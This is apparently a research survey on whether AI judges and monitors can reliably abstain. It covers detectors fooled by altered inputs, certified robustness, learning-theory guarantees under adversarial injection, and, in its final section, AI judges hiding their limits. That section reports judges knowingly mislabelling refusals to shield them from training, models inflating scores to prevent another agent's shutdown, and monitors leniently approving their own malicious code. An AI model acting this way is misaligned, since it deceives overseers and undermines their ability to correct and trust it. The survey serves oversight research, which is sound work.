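Not every classifier becomes highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved that networks based on distance to stored examples approach equal probabilities there. Their theorem about high confidence also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded. Language models read tokens from a fixed list and normally rescale their activations at each layer, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a language-model judge. It still refutes the general idea that a network must become less confident as its inputs get stranger.

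### How a guarantee weakens

The statistical guarantees described earlier assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the mix of cases changes by a limited amount, the guarantee weakens by a limited amount. Sort the accepted cases into kinds. Let P(k) be the share of kind k among accepted cases from the calibration source, Q(k) its share among new accepted cases, and e(k) the judge's error rate on that kind, which we assume stays the same. If no kind becomes more than w times as frequent, then Q(k) ≤ w · P(k), and

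new error rate = Σ Q(k) · e(k) ≤ w · Σ P(k) · e(k) ≤ w · a,

where a is the original bound on the error rate. With w = 10, a bound of 5% becomes 50%. With w = 20 it becomes 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

The actual error rate may be lower than the bound. In the earlier example, long proofs went from a tenth of the accepted cases to half, so w was 5 and a 5% error rate could have risen to 25%. It rose to only about 16% because the judge still got most of the long proofs right. An opponent who can pick out the cases the judge gets wrong can raise the error rate to the full bound.

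A developer who expects w to be at most 10 could calibrate to a target of 0.5% to stay within 5%. With δ at 0.1, that requires at least 460 accepted calibration cases with no errors. But w is usually unknown for a determined opponent. If the opponent finds a kind of input that the calibration source never produces, P(k) is zero and no value of w is large enough.

### A measured collapse, and checks of stability

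In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) measured how much a detector's performance can drop when inputs are altered to mislead it. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, to sort small photographs into some of the classes of a standard dataset, and treated the remaining classes as unfamiliar. Their basic detector flagged an image when CLIP spread its probability widely over the classes (high entropy). They then made small changes to the images to mislead the detector. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

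| Detector | No images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | All images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.899 | 0.138 | 0.027 |
| Entropy with MixDiff | 0.906 | 0.318 | 0.088 |
| MixDiff alone | 0.882 | 0.403 | 0.205 |

An AUROC of 0.138 means that the detector rated an altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one in about 86% of pairs. A supervisor relying on this detector would escalate familiar images to humans and handle the altered unfamiliar ones itself.

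MixDiff checks stability by blending the image with another picture and comparing the change in CLIP's output with the change for real members of the predicted class. If CLIP mistakes a train for a bus, blending in a camel weakens the resemblance to a bus more than it would for a real bus. The check recovered part of the loss, but every score on altered unfamiliar images stayed below 0.5. It also needs at least two extra runs of the model per image.

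Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) use a related check in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scoring an image by the lowest confidence they can find among slightly changed versions of it. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 37% to 31% with an ordinary classifier, and from 33% to 26% with one trained to resist small changes. But the unfamiliar images were natural ones, and an opponent who knew about the check could look for inputs on which confidence stays high even after small changes.

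### Robust training

Robust training (also called adversarial training) adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data so the model learns to handle them. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) start with a classifier trained this way and add layers that pull a slightly changed input back towards the original's internal state. They compared their detector, AROS, with eight others on 15 pairs of image datasets, altering both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. The table shows four of the nine detectors.

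| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| DHM | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| ATOM, designed to be robust | 0.914 | 0.056 |
| RODEO, designed to be robust | 0.821 | 0.444 |
| AROS | 0.820 | 0.740 |

AROS kept most of its performance on altered images but scored 0.11 below DHM on unaltered ones. A developer who expects only natural novelty would do better with DHM.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy on the original task. ACET, a method proposed by Hein and colleagues, trains a classifier to have low confidence on noise images and on the alterations of them that most raise its confidence. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) later used ACET to train a classifier on a dataset with 100 classes, and its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*).

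A model can give more correct verdicts on altered inputs without getting better at signaling which verdicts are wrong. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training reduces worst-case error without requiring calibration on altered inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) found only a weak relationship between robustness and the quality of uncertainty estimates in image classifiers. On altered images, the uncertainty estimates of strong existing methods no longer separated right predictions from wrong ones. The paper's training method, EV-AT, improved both robustness and uncertainty estimates, so the two goals are compatible.

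### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can raise its confidence above a stated limit. Meinke and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. If there are K classes, the confidence in class y is

q · (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − q) / K.

The classifier's probability is at most 1, so the confidence is at most 1/K + q · (K − 1)/K. For a judge with two verdicts, if q is provably below 0.2 for every small change to an input, the confidence stays below 0.6 even if the opponent completely fools the classifier.

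The method bounds q by replacing each pixel with the range of values the opponent could give it, then working out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. These ranges widen with each layer, so the second network has to be small.

The method, ProoD, loses almost no accuracy. It classified 94.99% of the ten-class photographs correctly, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training. GOOD, an earlier certified detector, reached only 87.4% in the same comparison, although *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which introduced it, described its loss of accuracy as almost nil.

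ProoD's guarantee is weak, however. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.983 on unaltered images, but the proof guaranteed only 0.533 when the opponent could change each pixel by 1% of its range. For an animal classifier shown photographs of aircraft, the guarantee was 0.674. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee at a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs, which is the kind of guarantee an escalation rule needs. The proof also covers only altered versions of unfamiliar inputs, so an opponent could still alter a familiar input to get a wrong verdict.

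*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors can't match adversarially trained ones against larger changes to an image, of about 3% of the pixel range. The adversarially trained detectors have no proof of robustness.

### Certificates for text

Researchers often certify text classifiers by randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of a text, removes or replaces words at random in each, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the majority verdict. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) builds its certificate on the share of copies that an opponent can't affect. Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy keeps 10 of them, and the opponent changes 2. About 81% of copies contain neither changed word, so at most 19% of the votes can switch. Each switched vote reduces the winner's lead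 by two, so the verdict is safe if the lead is above 38 percentage points. With 5 changed words the lead has to be above 83 points, and with 10 no lead is large enough. (The theorem as printed asks for a lead 100 points smaller than this count gives, which would certify verdicts that an opponent could flip.)

Such certificates cover only small changes. For a harmful-prompt detector built on GPT-4o, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified robustness to an average of about two changed tokens. That is fairly close to the paper's estimate of how many changes a prompt can take before its meaning changes, but it doesn't cover an opponent who rewords the whole prompt. Without smoothing, replacing a single word with a synonym can reverse a language model's classification of a sentence's sentiment, as *CluCERT* (2025) shows.

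A certificate of this kind guarantees that the verdict stays the same, which doesn't help if the verdict was already wrong. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes it from a certificate that limits how far the confidence can move. Escalation needs the second kind, because if the judge already passes a bad output with low confidence, an opponent only has to raise that confidence to avoid escalation.

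### Results for language-model judges

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine models that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. WildGuard was the best calibrated on ordinary prompts, with an average calibration error of 14.4%, but that error rose to 34.9% on prompts written to get around safety measures. It still classified those prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were right.) At that score, at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, which would escalate too many correct verdicts to humans. WildGuard's calibration didn't survive the change of inputs, but the result doesn't show that confident errors became common.

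*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for responses that four open models gave under several kinds of attack, then checked four safety judges against those labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For one of them, JailJudge, the AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no choice of threshold would have made it reliable. Combining judges didn't help, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

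These judges look worse here than they would in use because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Most of the labelled responses were harmless, so many of the errors were false alarms rather than confident misses. Attacks that generate many responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful end up selecting such false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

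Other work shows the more dangerous error, in which judges class harmful outputs as safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges against 15 kinds of manipulation and 8 defences, and found that robustness depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the strongest manipulations in that study could make judges class every harmful output as safe.

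### Testing against an opponent who adapts

A detector's score against an opponent who doesn't know about it is weak evidence of how it will perform against one who does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors of altered images and found that an opponent who targeted each one could evade all ten. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) observed that researchers still mostly tested detectors against opponents with no information about them. Such tests can overstate robustness. For example, Meinke and colleagues found ATOM much less robust than its developers had reported, and it scored 0.056 in the AROS comparison. AROS has so far been tested mainly by its own developers. Their tests included an adaptive one, which lowered its AUROC on one pair of datasets from 0.801 to 0.764.

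Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, reviewed 16 novelty detectors and credited only two with even partial robustness, although the altered images were designed to fool the classifier and not the detector. The last level of their proposed tests uses attackers who adapt to the detector, but they don't consider that level the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a camera that may photograph an unknown animal, but less so for a supervisor that grades a model trained on its verdicts, because training can teach the model to produce outputs that defeat the detector.

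A test of an abstaining supervisor should use an attacker who knows the judge, the confidence threshold and the novelty detector, and who searches for bad outputs that get past all of them at once. The tester should report selective risk on those outputs together with coverage on ordinary ones, since a supervisor can avoid being fooled by escalating everything. If the search fails, a stronger attacker might still succeed. A certificate addresses this by guaranteeing a minimum level of performance against every alteration it covers. For ProoD, the strongest alterations that Meinke and colleagues found brought the AUROC to within 0.014 of the guaranteed value, so a better attack of the same kind could lower it by at most that much.

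Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to spot implausible claims. Suppose a detector labels ordinary inputs correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels everything within a distance ε of them. Take an input that an opponent has altered by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts. One must exist, because the original is that close. Any accepted input found this way is within ε of the original, so its label is right. The detector therefore provides a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 without ever abstaining. The search is far too slow to use, but it needs no extra data. When Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and later tests broke many of them. The argument counts the rejection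 of an ordinary input as an error, so a supervisor can still gain robustness by giving up coverage. (The next section covers what a supervisor can guarantee against any opponent.)

### From images to text

The image experiments usually let the opponent see the whole model but change each pixel only slightly. A supervised model that writes text may learn only the judge's verdicts, which makes the search harder, but it can rewrite its entire answer as long as the answer remains bad. Defences that assume small changes don't cover such rewrites. The percentages from image studies are therefore poor estimates for a language-model judge, and could be too high or too low. The reasons for failure still apply, because a language-model judge's calibration is also an average over natural cases and its novelty detector is also a learned function. A developer has to run the adaptive test on a particular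 judge to measure how well it resists these inputs, and repeat the test when the judge or the supervised model changes.

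## Can abstention be guaranteed against an adversary?

Mathematical guarantees against an adversary exist, but they rest on assumptions that AI supervision rarely meets. Theorists have proved that a learner allowed to say "I don't know" can limit both its mistakes and its needless abstentions, even if an opponent chooses many of the inputs. These proofs cover every strategy the opponent could use, whereas the robustness measurements in the previous section covered only the attacks that someone tried. Unlike guarantees based on exchangeability, they don't need all cases to come from one source, but most of them require correct labels and a true rule that belongs to a known class.

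### Abstaining while the surviving rules disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that can abstain. An adversary picks every input, and the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". It sees the right answer only when it abstains. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit.

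The paper's example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who has which role. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible rules.

1. Ann and Bob come in. The two rules that make Cal the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four don't, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which leaves only those two rules.
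2. Ann and Cal come in. Both surviving rules predict peace, so the learner answers "no fight", although it has never seen this pair together.
3. Ann comes in alone. The rules disagree about whether she is the instigator, so the learner abstains. There is no fight, so the instigator must be Bob, and the learner can answer every later case.

Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so with six rules the learner abstains at most five times, whatever order the opponent chooses. It never gives a wrong answer, because the true rule is never eliminated.

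A learner that must never be wrong can have to abstain a huge number of times. Suppose an output passes only if it meets every required criterion on a list of 40, and the learner doesn't know which ones are required. A learner that answers "fail" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong could have to abstain on the order of 2²⁰ times (about a million).

Allowing one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. With 10,000 possible rules and two possible answers, a learner that may never err might abstain 9,999 times. A learner that may err once can give the more popular answer whenever fewer than 100 of the remaining rules support the other one, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least 100 rules, so there are at most 100 abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 100 rules, and each later abstention eliminates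 at least one of them, so the total stays below 200.

If the number of rules is infinite, the opponent may be able to force abstentions forever. Suppose a reply is harmful when its score, between 0 and 1, is above an unknown cutoff. The opponent can keep submitting replies whose scores are halfway between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. The surviving rules will disagree about each of these replies, so the supervisor will abstain every time.

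### Seeing the test cases in advance

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by letting the learner see all the test cases, without labels, before it decides which to answer. The learner first trains a classifier on labelled cases from an ordinary source. An opponent who knows everything about that classifier can then replace any number of the test cases, after which the learner chooses which cases to reject.

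Looking at the test cases together matters because an opponent who finds one error can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal, but a dense cluster of test cases where there is no training data is suspicious. Suppose the harmful scores form an unknown interval and all the training cases are harmless. The interval must then fit in a gap between two neighbouring training scores. If the learner abstains on the test cases in any gap that contains more than 50 of them, and answers "harmless" elsewhere, it makes at most 50 mistakes.

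Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of rules:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the test cases still accepted.
3. Reject every case on which the two disagree, then repeat until no such rule is left.

This limits mistakes because the true rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier were still wrong on many accepted cases, the search would find the true rule and continue. It also limits needless rejections because the algorithm never rejects a training case, and the unaltered test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

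How low these limits are depends on how flexible the class of rules is. Theorists measure this flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases on which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single score either way but can't label 0.3 harmful and 0.6 harmless. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, and linear classifiers with p features have a VC dimension of p + 1.

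With n labelled cases, n test cases and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that mistakes and needless rejections each stay below

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

as a share of the test set, with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 17% with 10,000 cases and 2% with a million. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. The mistakes are a share of all test cases, so if the learner accepts only a tenth of them, a 2% limit allows a fifth of its verdicts to be wrong.

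This approach could work for a judge that grades a finished evaluation, because it can wait for all the outputs, but not for a monitor that has to approve or block a command immediately.

### An opponent who adds cases to the stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, let cases arrive one at a time. At the start, the opponent picks a source of ordinary cases, which they call clean, and a true rule from a known class. Each round then has four steps:

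1. The opponent decides whether to inject a case.
2. If so, the opponent chooses any case at all. Otherwise, the round uses a fresh random case from the clean source.
3. The learner sees the case but not where it came from, and gives a verdict or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label, which always follows the true rule, even for injected cases.

Every wrong verdict counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the case was clean, meaning the opponent did not inject it. The learner can therefore abstain on any number of injected cases without penalty.

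If the learner knows the clean source, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner whose errors over T rounds satisfy

mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β

for any positive β. With a million rounds, d = 10 and β set to a million, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and wrongly abstains about twice, even if the opponent reacts to its verdicts.

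The cutoff rule shows why this works. Suppose scores of 0.40 or below are known to be harmless, scores of 0.60 or above are known to be harmful, and 20% of clean cases fall in between. A case arrives with a score of 0.45, with 5% of all clean cases between 0.40 and 0.45 and 15% between 0.45 and 0.60. The learner answers "harmless". If this is wrong, the cutoff must lie below 0.45, and the uncertain region shrinks from 20% of clean cases to 5%. Each mistake shrinks the region a lot, so the learner can't make many. It abstains only once the region contains less than one in a million clean cases, so a case that lands there is almost certainly an injection.

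### When the clean source is unknown

A real supervisor usually has only the mixed stream, and estimating the clean source from it is risky. For example, an opponent could repeat one familiar case thousands of times and make the stream look more settled than the clean source is. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class with a finite VC dimension, as long as the opponent fixes all the injections in advance. With equal weight on the two kinds of error, each grew in proportion to T^(3/4).

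Blanchard and colleagues later found the best possible trade-off for this kind of opponent. For any a from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to about Tᵃ if it accepts about d · T¹⁻ᵃ expected abstentions on clean cases. The table shows some options for a million cases and d = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Mistakes | Abstentions on clean cases |
|---|---|
| 32 | 320,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
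| 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 32,000 | 320 |

The number of mistakes multiplied by the number of needless abstentions is always about d · T, here 10 million, so halving the mistakes doubles the needless abstentions. The two numbers are equal at √(dT), or about 3,200 each.

No learner can beat this trade-off on every class. Edelman and Goel (2026) had already proved the limit for one class with a VC dimension of 1, in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. As a rough example, suppose a million cases come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block has its own 1,000 kinds of case, and exactly one of them is bad. Finding the bad kind in one block doesn't help with the next. The clean source produced only one of the blocks, and the learner can't tell which. When a new kind of case appears, the learner has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong if it calls the case good, and a 1 in 1,000 chance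 of abstaining on a clean case if it abstains. Over a million cases, it can expect on the order of 1,000 errors whatever it does. A learner that knew the clean source would recognize the clean block and could abstain on all the others.

With the missing constants included, the proof guarantees at most about 21,500 mistakes at the table's balanced setting, rather than 3,200. The proof of the lower limit guarantees only that the two kinds of error add up to at least 3. The theorem therefore shows how errors grow (four times as many cases means about twice as many errors), but not how many a particular supervisor would make.

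The proof also assumes that the opponent doesn't react to earlier clean cases. Since clean cases arrive in random order, the newest one is no more likely than any earlier one to trigger an abstention, and only a limited number of cases can do so. If injections depend on earlier clean cases, reordering the clean cases would change the injections too, and the argument fails. Against opponents who react, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. With p features and T cases, their limit on abstentions includes a factor of p⁵ · (log T)⁵. For ten features and a million cases, this factor is about 50 billion, so the limit far exceeds the number of cases and guarantees nothing. Whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a useful guarantee against such opponents is an open question.

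This matters for AI supervision because a model trained on a judge's verdicts reacts to them. For example, its outputs at step 200 depend on which outputs the judge approved at step 100.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Apart from "knows what it knows" learning, all these approaches allow some mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it the right action for that case. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The agent never sees them, so it learns only by asking. The goal is to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

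In general, no such guarantee is possible. If the share of cases on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor it asks is perfectly safe. Suppose the agent faces a million cases spread evenly over 10,000 kinds. For each kind, only one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action for one kind doesn't help with another. If the agent asks 1,000 times, at least 9,000 kinds remain unknown, so it has to guess on at least 900,000 cases and gets about 450,000 wrong. In the construction that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use, a wrong action might carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000. But over 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

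The result is much better when the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is learnable by standard methods. (This means either a finite VC dimension with inputs that the opponent can't choose too precisely, or a stronger condition called finite Littlestone dimension.) The agent also needs similar cases to have similar answers. Its algorithm has three parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and picks a policy at random according to the weights.
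- It asks the mentor about a random sample of cases, whether or not they look unusual.
- It also asks when a case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.

The weights keep mistakes rare. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake by allowing only actions that the mentor took in a similar case. The random sample resembles an audit, except that the mentor answers before the agent acts. As the number of cases grows, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of cases on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero.

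But they may go to zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each case, the upper bound on added risk shrinks like T to the power −1/(2n + 1), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows this for a million cases.

| Numbers per case | Factor in the limit on added risk | Share of cases on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

When each case is represented by ten numbers, halving the risk factor requires about two million times as many cases. Language models represent each text with thousands of numbers, so this limit would be useless for them unless a much shorter representation captured everything relevant.

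*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI supervisors?

Most of these proofs assume that one fixed rule from a known class gives the right verdict on every case. This is plausible for a narrow question, such as whether a command deletes files outside a project folder, but much less so for the quality of an essay or for a content policy that changes every few months. A very flexible class would be more likely to contain the true rule, but the balanced limit of √(dT) is informative only when the cases outnumber d, the class's VC dimension. For a neural network, d generally grows with the number of parameters,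 which can be in the billions for a language model.

A developer could instead keep the language model fixed and learn a linear rule from 1,000 of its features. For a million cases, the balanced limit would be about 32,000 errors of each kind, again ignoring constants. But the true rule may not be linear in those features, just as no linear rule could fully separate cats from dogs in the image classifier described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, that total can be around 10%. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) extends the "knows what it knows" standard to cases where no rule in the class is exactly right.

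Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a learner that works by elimination can eliminate the true rule. If someone had told the bar owner that Ann and Bob didn't fight, the learner would have discarded the true rule. Its remaining rules could then agree on a wrong answer, which it would give with complete certainty. Repeated labels can reduce this risk but take a lot of work. Estimating the share of people who would call one response harmful, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes 185 labels by Li, Littman and Walsh's formula. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) allows for random label errors in the injection model but obtains guarantees only for cutoff rules. It also corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs.

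The mentor results compare the agent with the mentor, so they don't show that the agent is safe if the mentor isn't. If a human reviewer would approve a dangerous command, an agent that learns to match the reviewer will approve it too. This limit matters because many AI supervisors will judge work that their human reviewers also find hard. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can supervise a high-stakes application with near-perfect safety, it may be better not to build it.

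Similar cases don't always have similar answers either. Changing one sign can make a correct proof wrong while leaving the text almost identical. The theory requires only that some description of the cases puts the two proofs far apart. The agent doesn't need information about why that description is suitable, but it must still use the description to check distance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest using a novelty detector's score for this check. An opponent who can fool the detector could then prevent the agent from asking for help.

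The injection model also assumes feedback that most AI supervisors don't get. Its learner sees the correct label after every case or, in a harder version, after every verdict but not after an abstention. This feedback suits one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and soon gets the correct answer. An AI supervisor usually gets a human label only when it escalates. "Knows what it knows" learning and the mentor model fit this better, because their learners get answers only when they request them.

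Escalating injected cases also takes reviewers' time. If an opponent adds 500,000 strange cases to a stream, a learner that abstains on all of them gets a perfect score in the injection model, but people have to review all 500,000. If the number of reviewers is fixed, those cases could crowd out the clean ones that need a human.

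## Would an AI supervisor hide that it is out of its depth?

There is no clear example yet of an AI supervisor deliberately hiding that it couldn't judge a case, but there is good evidence for two related behaviours. AI judges are often too lenient towards their own work, and in experiments some have knowingly given a wrong label because they objected to how developers would use the right one. Most failures to abstain probably have more ordinary causes, such as overconfidence, but each cause needs a different remedy.

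### Four explanations for a missing abstention

Suppose an AI judge approves a long proof with 0.97 confidence, although it can't follow the argument. It may honestly overrate its judgment. Its training may have taught it to give a verdict even when it is unsure, which Kalai and colleagues argue most tests encourage. It may be lenient because it, or a similar model, wrote the proof. Or it may be hiding its ignorance to serve some goal, which is called strategic non-abstention.

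A developer can look for the cause by keeping the proof the same and changing one other thing at a time.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest overconfidence | No measure of confidence, including a probe of the judge's activations, separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones |
| Training that rewards answering | A probe predicts the errors, and the judge abstains more when its instructions set a heavy penalty for wrong verdicts |
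| Leniency | The verdict changes when the same proof seems to come from a different author |
| Strategic non-abstention | A probe predicts the errors, but the judge's verdict or stated confidence depends on how people will use the verdict or whether they will check it |

None of these tests is conclusive. A probe can fail because the developer trained it on too few examples, and a judge that always concealed its ignorance would show no change. A single verdict can also have several causes.

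### Leniency towards a model's own work

Research on this began with self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over other models'. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

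Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the action fixed and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. Ten models rated code changes and computer actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to a turn in which the model seemed to have produced them. All ten rated at least some actions as safer or more correct in the follow-up format. In one test, this format made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just written the code, and telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

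The leniency applied mostly to bad work. The model's ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly in new conversations (AUROC 0.99), but less well when it rated its code in the same response that produced it (0.89). Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of other models' actions, so they could miss this problem. Reviewing each action in a new conversation avoids much of it.

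Some self-preference remains even in a new conversation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so judges seem to favour their own work even when they aren't told who wrote it.

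Judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard measure of similarity:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The version in the paper also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

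Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from a range of models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B as correct. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Even after accounting for each model's accuracy, judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

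A judge may give extra marks to similar models because they make similar mistakes to its own, rather than because it favours them. Without the correct answer, it will pass any mistake it would have made itself. A developer could test this by giving the judge the correct answers. If the extra marks disappear, shared mistakes were the cause.

### The argument for strategic non-abstention

The argument has four premises:

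1. The supervisor has goals that its verdicts affect.
2. It knows when it can't judge a case.
3. It expects that concealing this will serve its goals.
4. It expects not to be caught.

Some AI judges change their verdicts to favour an outcome, which gives them a goal in the sense the first premise requires, even though they only produce labels and might seem to have no stake in what happens next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the right label was plainly "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judges about how the labels would be used. The table shows how often two Claude judges gave the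 wrong label, out of 90 calls per condition.

| Condition | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of the labels | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

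The transcripts were the same throughout, so the stated use of the label must have caused the difference between the first two rows. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose "compliant" so that training wouldn't remove the refusal. Some other errors came from a loose definition of "compliant", since a judge could argue that an ethical refusal complied with higher-level rules.

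GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of calls in the first condition. This doesn't show that they are more reliable, because Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. The experiment shows that goals can affect verdicts, but it doesn't show a judge hiding ignorance, because the judges knew the right answer.

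A model can also change its verdict to protect another model. In one scenario from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a model had to score 20 answers from another AI agent, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's shutdown. The answers were designed to fail. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models inflated the scores, though nobody had asked them to protect the agent. All eight models in the study protected other agents in some way, and some behaved better when they thought people were watching.

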